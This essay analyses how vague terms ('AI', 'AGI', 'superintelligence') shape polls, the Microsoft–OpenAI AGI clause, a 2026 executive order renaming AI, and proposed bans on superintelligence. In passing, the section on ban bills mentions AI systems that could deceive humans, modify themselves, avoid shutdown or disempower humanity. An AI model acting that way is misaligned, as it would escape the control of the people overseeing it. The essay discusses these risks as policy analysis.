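Forecasters can at least read a definition before they answer. People who take part in an opinion poll often have to supply their own.

Even questions about plain "AI" give varied results. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a range of 22 points, since a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Wording may not explain all of it either, because the pollsters also asked at different times and may have found their respondents in different ways. But a majority gave a worried answer in all five polls, which makes the general result more convincing than any single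 figure.

Respondents have to guess more about what "superintelligence" means. In September 2026, an AI researcher named Coxon warned in Common Dreams that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A few weeks later, the heads of Meta and other companies were using the same word for their ordinary AI products. Someone who had read only the warning would probably answer a question about banning superintelligence very differently from someone who had read only the company news.

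A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose 40% of respondents think that superintelligence means a machine far beyond any human, and 80% of this group want to ban it. The other 60% think it means advanced chatbots, and 30% of them want a ban. The poll reports that 50% of people support a ban:

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

The word then becomes fashionable in advertising, and the share who think of a machine far beyond humans falls to 20%. Support drops to 40%:

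0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

A newspaper would report that the public had become less worried, even though nobody had changed their mind about chatbots or about machines that surpass humans. Repeating the same question every year, normally the best way to measure a trend, doesn't prevent this mistake if the meaning of the word changes between polls.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. The survey compared several approaches to overseeing advanced AI and checked whether people's preferences stayed the same when the wording changed. Most voters preferred measures to make AI safer to use over either a ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop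 it. Some of these people might still say yes if a pollster asked only whether they supported a ban on superintelligence, because they would have no other way to express concern.

A poll that asks about superintelligence without defining it can show that people are uneasy about very powerful AI, but not how many of them support a particular bill to ban it. To measure that, the pollster has to explain what the bill would prohibit. "Should the government ban AI systems that are better than the best humans at nearly all mental work?" is longer than "Should the government ban superintelligence?", but the people who answer yes to it have agreed to roughly the same thing.

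A definition can also push people towards an answer. If the pollster adds that many scientists fear such machines could kill everyone, support for a ban will probably rise, but the poll will no longer measure what people thought before the call. Pollsters could ask respondents what they think the word means, ask about the policy, then read out a definition and ask about the policy again. Comparing the two policy answers would show how much the definition changed them.

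### Experiments that change only the name

In 2022, the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues published two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on how a system's name affects what people think of it. They described the same decision-making computer systems to randomly assigned groups and changed only the name, using "artificial intelligence", "algorithms", "computer programs" or one of several others. The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

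This is good evidence that names influence opinions, because participants who read "artificial intelligence" and those who read "computer program" were otherwise judging the same thing. Langer and colleagues did not test "AGI" or "superintelligence". Those terms could have a larger effect because they are more dramatic, or a smaller one because many people would not recognise them.

The experiments also don't show that a name made anyone reason badly. To show that, researchers would need to ask questions that have correct answers. For example, they could describe a system that reads X-rays better than any doctor and does nothing else, call it "narrow AI" for one group and "superintelligence" for the other, and ask whether it could also plan a military campaign. If the second group said yes more often, the name would have led some of them to a false conclusion. Lower trust in a system called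 "artificial intelligence" is harder to judge, because it might be justified.

Such an experiment would need a large sample. If a pollster divides 1,000 people equally between two versions of a yes-or-no question, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance. An ordinary poll could therefore miss a modest effect of the name on public opinion.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

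The parties to a contract have to agree on what its terms mean, because money depends on them. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 with $1 billion and later committed about $13 billion in total. In return, it received rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. But OpenAI said on its website that the licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The site defined AGI in much the same words as the company's charter, as a system that outperforms people at most valuable work.

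The clause was meant to stop one company from owning something that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone's benefit. It also gave the two partners opposite interests, because OpenAI could keep its best technology from Microsoft once it declared AGI, and Microsoft would gain from any delay. The charter's definition was too vague about "most" to settle a dispute between them well.

In December 2024, news reports said that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate $100 billion in profits. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions and potential impacts, lists this definition and cites a TechCrunch report about the agreement.

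Defining AGI by profits makes some sense in a contract, because profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but it is a poor description of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that chose advertisements extremely well. It could also build a machine that did every human job, give it away, and earn nothing. METR's briefing mentions another economic test, growth of 10% a year in the world economy, and traces it to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. That would be a very high bar, which suited Microsoft.

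Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, tried to use the clause when he sued the company in a California court in February 2024. He argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it. He relied partly on Microsoft researchers, who had written in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of AGI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes, people largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

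Musk's argument depended on switching definitions. A researcher could call GPT-4 an early AGI without believing that it met the charter's standard. On Morris and colleagues' grid, the chatbots of 2023 were three levels below the charter's definition. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August, so the first court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies also made fewer terms depend on the declaration.

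| Right or payment | Terms announced in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Last until 2032 and include models made after AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service | Lasts until AGI |

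Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the term "AGI". Press reports put that share at about 20%, or about $2 billion for every $10 billion OpenAI took in. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services were part of the same announcement but did not depend on AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. A definition isn't false just because its author profits from it, but that author is a poor choice to judge whether a system meets it. The panel was an improvement on the original clause, which let OpenAI's board make that decision although OpenAI stood to gain from it. Under the new clause, a remark like Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" could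 not by itself have ended Microsoft's payments.

The announcement did not say what definition the panel would use. Independent experts can disagree about AGI as easily as experts with a stake in the outcome, and a panel that required median human performance on most mental tasks might reach the opposite verdict from one that applied the charter. Choosing the members could therefore amount to choosing the definition. Both companies had good lawyers and understood that the word was vague, so the clause does not show that they were confused by it. They protected themselves mostly by putting dates such as 2030 and 2032 in the contract, which do not require a panel's interpretation.

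## Superintelligence as a term in United States policy

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win the race with China. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Trump was renaming a technology that millions of people already use, whereas Sanders and Casar wanted to stop companies from building machines that people might not be able to control.

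### From a speech to an executive order

Trump complained that the word "artificial" in the old name "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026) reported on the day of the speech that the new name would apply to official documents.

The president then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and that the order issued afterward cites no other consultation. The vote can't show whether people wanted a new name, because "artificial intelligence" was not an option.

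On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The copy he posted online also carried the signatures of six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their signatures have no legal effect, but they made it look as though the industry approved of the order.

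The order told federal departments and agencies to start using the new name. It also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to send the president proposed legislation defining Super Intelligence, including any changes to the existing legal definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page tracking the order, gives the deadline as 28 November. No draft appears to be public as of early December, but the order did not require Kratsios to publish one, so it is unclear whether he met the deadline.

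His speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September is the best clue to what he might propose. He stressed the technology's economic and scientific benefits and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects any new definition to build on these points. They could well influence the rest of a bill, but they are about how governments should treat the technology, so they don't settle which systems the definition should cover.

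### What the order changes

For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives set by people.

A spam filter meets this definition of Super Intelligence. It runs on a machine, and people gave it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It predicts whether each message is junk and decides where to put it, which changes the inbox, a virtual environment. The definition sets no minimum for breadth or performance, so it also covers a filter that misses half the spam.

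The new name applies, to the "maximum extent permitted by law", to future executive branch letters, press statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone with the authority to change it does so.

Suppose an agency bought fraud-detection software in 2025, and the contract requires the supplier to test its "AI system" every year. In 2027 an official writes to the supplier asking for the latest test results for its "Super Intelligence system". The letter follows the order, while the contract still uses the old term, and the supplier's duties have not changed. The main risk is that a new employee searches the contract for "Super Intelligence", finds nothing and concludes that the letter is a mistake.

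A new definition from Congress could change more than the name. Wiley identifies several laws that might need amending, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise federal AI research and standards work. Kratsios has at least three options:

- He could keep the current definition and change only the name. Federal law would then permanently classify spam filters as Super Intelligence.
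- He could replace it with a narrower definition that covers only the most capable systems. That would suit the name better, but programmes that Congress set up for all AI might lose their authority over ordinary systems.
- He could add a narrower definition and leave the definition of AI in place. This would be the clearest choice, but agencies that have spent months calling everything Super Intelligence would have to go back to saying "AI" for most of it.

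### The administration's reasons

The administration mainly argues that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order objects that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. According to the order, frontier systems now go well beyond copying or automating "discrete aspects of human intelligence", and also help people to be more creative and to achieve things in science and medicine that were previously impossible.

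This is a reasonable complaint about the old name. "Artificial" can mean made by people, as in "artificial light", but it can also mean fake, as in "artificial flowers". An AI that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove is not copying anyone's proof.

However, the argument is about frontier systems, while the order renames all AI. A spam filter automates one discrete aspect of human intelligence, which is what the order contrasts with Super Intelligence. The administration's reasons don't support applying the term to a spam filter, though they would support a new name for the most capable systems, or a less misleading name for AI in general, such as "machine intelligence".

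Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, offered another defence of the new name, telling Newsweek that it recognises an evolution from specialised algorithms towards more versatile systems (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But Zidkia defines superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, so on his account the name describes where the technology is going rather than what it can do today.

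### Objections to the name

The most obvious objection to the name is that it already had a meaning. The day after the speech, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate. Governments often give programmes aspirational names, usually without harm, but this aspiration might come true. If somebody builds a machine that far surpasses people, federal officials will need a word for it, and they will already be using the obvious one for ordinary software such as email filters.

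The order's spelling does not solve this problem. It uses two capitalised words, while researchers and companies normally write "superintelligence" as one word with a small *s*. The difference is inaudible in speech, and writers have not kept to it consistently. Roll Call spelled the president's new name as one word when it quoted his UN speech, as did Dickey's summary in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals. Representative Ted Lieu of California used two words for the older meaning.

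Lawyers have raised more practical problems. Dickey's analysis describes the order as a terminology challenge for governance programmes, the policies and checks organisations use to manage their use of AI. Wiley warns that federal wording could diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance rules. A company that sells software to both the federal government and California may need two versions of the same document.

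For now, a company can solve this problem by adding one sentence to its documents saying that the two terms cover exactly the same systems. That will stop working if Congress gives Super Intelligence a different definition. Each document would then have to specify which definition applied when it was written.

### Compliance and resistance

On 8 October the president wrote that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", although his own White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). Later that month he promised to remove the term from relevant documents. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this included documents outside the federal government.

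The administration has also used the name for a new body. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton is the director of national intelligence, so "intelligence" means different things in his two titles.

Giella found in early December that officials had mostly complied with the order, but that several agencies were using both terms:

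- The State Department calls Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the global AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". Further down the same page, it uses "AI" four times.
- The Energy Department announced research awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

Mixed wording does not necessarily mean officials are resisting. Inside the Suits points out that the order set no date for the switch, so a page that still says "AI" does not violate it. Some names are also awkward to change. For example, the Energy Department's AI-extended Interfacial Separations project, or AXIS, would lose the first letter of its acronym.

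The change matters more at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary AI standards and guidance that companies use to manage risks. By 2 October, NIST had posted a notice that it was "working to update its communications" to include the new term. If it also changes the wording of its technical guidance, readers will have to match "Super Intelligence" in an American document with "artificial intelligence" in international standards on the same subject.

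On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-10-26, directing state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella writes that this directly contradicts Trump's order. The two policies are opposed, but they don't conflict legally, because each applies only to its own government's agencies. A company in San Francisco can therefore receive a federal letter that calls its chatbot "Super Intelligence" and a state letter that calls the same chatbot "artificial intelligence".

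Congress does not have to follow the order either. On 1 December Lieu wrote that he could "guarantee" that Congress would not use the name SI from next year, except for a frontier language model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". He can't guarantee what the other 534 members will say, but his exception is sensible because it reserves the term for systems that might deserve it.

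### Proposals to ban superintelligence

While the administration was applying the word to all AI, other people were trying to outlaw what it used to mean.

The best-known appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, which refers to "virtually all domains of interest".

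"All humans" could mean every human individually or all of them working together, and the second would be a much harder standard to meet. The Statement can leave this open because it is a petition, but a law with criminal penalties would have to specify which meaning applies.

The bill that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026 does have criminal penalties. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

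- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules for it.
- The agency monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, supervises the destruction of a superintelligence.
- A person who breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison, and a company faces the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it.

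A system meets their definition if it can "match or exceed" human mental abilities across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also meets the definition if it is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The word "match" means the bill covers machines that only equal people, which most researchers would call AGI. "A broad range" is also a weaker requirement than "most cognitive tasks", let alone "virtually all domains", so the bill uses the word "superintelligence" for systems that may not even qualify as AGI. Readers can easily miss this. Roll Call's article, for example, describes the bill as banning AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains".

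The table applies each definition to a chess engine, a current frontier model (Claude Fable 5.2) and an imaginary machine that meets Bostrom's definition.

| Definition | Chess engine | Claude Fable 5.2 | Bostrom's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar: human-level across a broad range | No | Arguably yes | Yes |
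| Sanders–Casar: able to disempower humanity | No | Not shown | Probably |

The order covers the chess engine because the engine recommends or chooses moves to achieve an objective people gave it, winning the game. The Statement and the bill both exclude the engine because it only plays chess.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the difficult case. It does not meet the Statement's definition, because it fell short of human professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the bill's definition doesn't require a system to do every kind of work. Leading models can write, translate, program and do advanced mathematics at least as well as many educated adults, and a prosecutor could plausibly call that a broad range. A defence lawyer would ask which humans are the basis for comparison and how many tasks make a range broad, and the summary specifies neither.

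If current models count, the ban would apply to products that many millions of people use, and the agency might have to supervise their destruction. Casar probably does not intend this, since he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Replacing "match or exceed" with "far exceed", and "a broad range" with "virtually all", would make the definition consistent with Bostrom's. It would also make the ban take effect later, and the sponsors may think it would be too late to wait for clearly superhuman machines.

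The phrase about easy modification matters because the same model can perform much better with different software around it, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Without the phrase, a company could release a model that fell just short of the limit and let its customers add the software that would take it past the limit.

The disempowerment test has a different advantage, because it depends on how dangerous a system is, not how broad its abilities are. A narrow system that could disable a country's power grid and communications might meet it, even if it could not hold a conversation. But nobody can directly test whether a machine could disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to estimate this from smaller tests, such as whether it can break into a protected computer or avoid being shut down.

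The bill also bans systems with what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Helping to design weapons is a fairly clear sign of danger, but deceiving humans is not, because a poker program deceives its opponents whenever it bluffs. The final text would need to exclude such cases.

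The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence more narrowly. It also requires a system to match human performance, but across most domains. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods and have the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill would mainly set up a federal testing programme rather than impose an immediate ban.

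Even some people who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not make its own companies pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one was reached.

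In early December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### One sentence with two meanings

Suppose a voter writes to a member of Congress: "Congress should prohibit super intelligence." An aide who follows the executive order's definition would think the voter wanted to outlaw:

- spam filters and the software that banks use to detect stolen cards;
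- chess engines and apps that recommend a route to work;
- AlphaFold and programs that help doctors to read X-rays;
- every chatbot, including the small ones that run on a laptop;
- the AI projects that the Energy Department has just funded.

An aide who follows Bostrom or the Statement would have a much shorter list:

- developing a machine that is far better than people in virtually all domains;
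- deploying or selling such a machine;
- perhaps starting a project that is meant to produce one, depending on how the law treats attempts.

Every AI product on sale today would remain legal under the second reading. The Sanders–Casar definition falls between the two readings, because it would allow spam filters but might ban the best chatbots.

A court would be unlikely to confuse these meanings, because serious bills define their main terms and a judge would apply the definition in the law. The sponsors also write "artificial superintelligence", which a careful lawyer would distinguish from "Super Intelligence". But officials would have trouble explaining the law to everyone else. If the bill passed while the order was still in force, they would have to tell companies in federal guidance that Super Intelligence is legal and encouraged, but that building artificial superintelligence can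 lead to 20 years in prison.

The double meaning could also produce bad arguments. For example, an official might say that federal agencies use Super Intelligence every day without a disaster, and conclude that Sanders is wrong to call superintelligence dangerous. The statement about federal agencies would be true, but the safe use of spam filters and chatbots is not evidence that a machine that can outthink everyone who tries to control it would be safe.

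Even the president has used both meanings. On 4 December he said that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and called for some care. The first remark was about the new name for all AI. The warning makes sense only for very powerful systems, not for simple tools such as spam filters.

Meta has a similar problem, since Zuckerberg now uses "superintelligence" for the company's ordinary AI. Giella quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". An investor who took both men literally would conclude that Meta already sells the kind of system Wang warned about.

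### Documented and predicted harms

So far, the documented effects of the order are small. Agencies have published pages with mixed terminology, NIST has had to revise its communications, and lawyers have written explanations for their clients. The federal government and California now officially use different names for the same technology. All of this takes time and money, although nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much.

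The more serious harms are still only predictions. Wiley writes only that the order "may have other ramifications" if the terms diverge, and there is no well-known case of a company breaking a rule, losing a contract or going to court because of the new name. No one has published a study of whether Americans misunderstand proposals to ban superintelligence because the government uses the same word for AI. The experiments by Langer and colleagues make it plausible that the name has some effect on opinion, but they did not test this name.

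Researchers could test the prediction fairly cheaply. They could randomly assign people to read an official notice that calls an agency's email filter either "AI" or "Super Intelligence". Everyone would then read the same news story about a proposed ban on superintelligence and say whether the ban would apply to the filter.

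## Arguments for and against insisting on exact terms

The documented harms of the new federal name are small so far, so it is fair to ask whether exact terms are worth the trouble. The case for them runs as follows:

1. The four terms have different meanings, so a system can fit one without fitting the others.
2. Many people treat the terms as synonyms, or as stages of one process.
3. This leads some of them to wrong conclusions about risk, timing or law.
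4. Stating a definition prevents some of those errors.

If all four premises are true, people who use these terms in an argument that matters should say what they mean by them.

### Testing the premises

The first premise, that the terms mean different things, is the best supported because a few examples prove it. Stockfish is a narrow AI that plays chess at a superhuman level, and GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 although few people thought it was AGI. Superintelligence is a partial exception because it would also count as AGI, though an AGI need not be a superintelligence.

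There is decent evidence for the second premise. In 2023 the AIMS survey asked a representative sample of Americans how many years away several kinds of AI were. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that, excluding people who answered "never", the median was two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* says respondents received no definitions. They seem to have treated AGI as an early stage, though researchers usually define it as roughly human-level AI. Some may have taken "general" to mean versatile, which ChatGPT already was. But these are medians of answers to separate questions, and five years is a popular round number, so they don't show how any one person ordered the stages.

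Specialists mix up terms too. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) criticizes researchers for using "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably, although "human-like" describes how a machine thinks and "human-level" describes how well it thinks.

The third premise is easy to illustrate but hard to measure. In December 2023, forecasts on Metaculus implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI. That order makes no sense under the usual definitions and resulted from the conditions attached to each question. A reader who saw only the labels would have drawn the wrong conclusion about timing. Similarly, someone who thinks only AGI is dangerous would overlook the narrow drug-discovery system that proposed chemical weapons.

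These examples show how an error could happen, but not how often it does. Kriuk blames much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived on people who use different definitions without saying so. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the cases. The polling firm Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, came closer to measuring the problem for the term "AI". It asked 500 American adults whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then interviewed them about what they had pictured. Of those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater, compared with 31% of those who also considered society.

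An official who read only the overall figure of 50% would miss this split. However, defining AI would not have removed it, because two people can picture the same chatbot while one thinks about writing emails and the other about unemployment.

The fourth premise has the least evidence. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests giving survey participants different definitions of AI and comparing their answers, which would be a good start. There is also some evidence that definitions often fail. The 2023 survey of AI researchers defined both of its milestones, yet the dates given for the two were hard to reconcile, and some specialists later misreported the definitions.

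Still, the argument for exact terms depends only on definitions preventing some errors, and a reader who has a definition can at least check whether a headline matches it. Stating a definition usually takes one sentence. The argument is strong enough to justify that effort, but not to justify correcting everyone who says "AGI" in casual conversation.

### Vague terms work better from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks vague terms can still be useful. People have useful discussions about love and justice, though both are vague. In a 2026 post, Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. When every real system could do only one thing, such as filtering spam, the term "AGI" told listeners roughly what the speaker had in mind, and it didn't matter if each listener thought of a different one of those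 ideas.

The best current AI systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others, partly because their abilities are so uneven. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, one person can use "AGI" to mean a 2025 chatbot with tools, while another means a system that could run civilisation without people. Toner concludes that people should stop using the term as a milestone.

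In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Los Angeles knows that the Bay Area is a long way off. Several hours later, the passengers may start arguing about whether San Jose counts as part of it. Their argument is a sign that they are getting close, and it doesn't show that the Bay Area is an incoherent idea.

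Toner and Irving agree that a vague word causes more disputes as the thing it describes gets nearer. Toner concludes that people who need to coordinate should use more specific words, while Irving concludes that critics can't infer from the disputes that AGI is meaningless or far away. These conclusions are compatible, since someone can believe AGI is near and still ask for more specific words.

Irving's comparison works only if the meaning of the word stays roughly fixed. People would also argue about the boundary if towns a hundred miles away started calling themselves part of the Bay Area to raise house prices. Companies have a similar reason to stretch "AGI". Before treating ambiguity about whether a system is AGI as evidence that AGI is near, one has to check that the systems have improved and that the meaning of the term hasn't simply changed.

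Toner's suggested replacement has the same problem. Toner still likes "superintelligence" as a rough term for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still a long way off. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, agrees about AGI but argues that superintelligence is also too vague, and that it is not so far off in fields where a computer can check the answers. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 support the second point. Meta and the US government also now apply the word to ordinary AI, which makes it confusing even though nobody has yet built what it used to describe.

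### Gallie's contested concepts

A different objection is that people will always disagree about what "AGI" should mean, so no definition can settle the matter. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". His examples included art, democracy and social justice.

Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and another on swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. They argue about which team is best and what "best" means, and they can give good reasons without ever settling the question.

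A concept is essentially contested, in Gallie's sense, if it meets five conditions:

- Using it praises an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
- What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some understanding of why.

But some words start endless arguments merely because they cover two different ideas that nobody has separated. Gallie therefore added two conditions that justify continuing to use a contested concept. All sides must trace the concept to a shared model, as many kinds of democrats trace democracy to the French Revolution. Their competition must also plausibly help sustain or develop what they all admire.

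J. E. Aguilera Briones applies this to AI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. To call something intelligent is to praise it, the concept has many parts and is open to revision, and people who use it differently know that they disagree. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they share a model example of intelligence, and predicts only that better AI will not by itself end the dispute.

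The human mind is the obvious candidate for a shared model of general intelligence. Chollet focuses on how efficiently people learn, OpenAI's charter on the work they do, and Hendrycks and his co-authors on their whole range of abilities. These could be different views of which parts of human intelligence matter most. Competition between the approaches has also been productive, giving researchers the ARC puzzles and the ten-domain score. But some critics reject this model because they deny that even human intelligence is general.

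AGI may instead be one of Gallie's merely confused words. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* suggests that rival definitions may answer different questions "posed in the same word". If so, much of the dispute would end if everyone used separate names for a machine that learns like a person and a machine that can do most jobs.

Whether people need to agree on a definition probably depends on the dispute. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra can replace an accountant doesn't need to settle what intelligence is. But people who disagree about which abilities society should try to build have a real disagreement about values, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that definitions of AGI often present such choices as purely technical.

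*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* adds that lasting disagreement can be healthy. Some scholars think privacy benefits from being a contested concept, because its meaning can adapt to new technology. The danger is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they have the same goal.

Disagreement over what AGI means is not a good reason to leave the word undefined. A speaker who says "by AGI I mean a system that can do most desk jobs" isn't claiming to settle the question for everyone, and listeners who prefer another definition can still evaluate the speaker's claim. The objection also barely applies to "narrow AI", since hardly anyone disputes that a chess engine qualifies.

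### A procedure for judging definitions

Aguilera Briones doubts that one true definition will emerge, so he proposes a way to judge whether a definition is good enough for a public decision. An evaluator first scores the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. The table gives his scores for three definitions: the one in OpenAI's charter, the educated-adult profile in *A Definition of AGI*, and the loose idea of a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

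| Criterion | OpenAI's charter | Educated-adult profile | Loose human-level definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | Partial | High | Partial |
| Does it require breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results? | Partial | High | Low |
| Does it say whether the system must act autonomously? | Partial | Partial | Low |
| Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans? | Partial | High | Low |
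| Does it keep the same meaning over time? | Partial | Partial | Low |

The evaluator then asks who wrote the definition and who has a stake in it, as mattered in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, and records whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict. There is no total score, because a technically excellent definition might still let a company judge its own product.

The scores involve judgement. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", but gets only a partial score for autonomy because it doesn't specify how to verify this. Another evaluator might score it higher. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent evaluators would agree.

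The obvious objection is that the procedure is one more framework written by someone with an interest in its success. Aguilera Briones admits this, and says its adoption would help him professionally. He replies that the procedure doesn't declare any system to be AGI, and that anyone can inspect the criteria and propose others. This is reasonable, but it doesn't make the criteria neutral. They suit public verdicts, such as whether a company has met a condition in a contract. An official who wanted an early warning of danger might accept a less exact definition, even if it sometimes led to false alarms.

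### Does a careful definition help the sellers?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender have a more political objection. They describe AGI as "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they think its definitions mostly suit the companies that claim to be building it. They also think that taking the idea seriously encourages people to believe a program that predicts words can fix social problems, and gives powerful people an excuse to neglect present ones, as when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said not to worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. On this view, scholars who carefully define AGI give a sales pitch scientific credibility.

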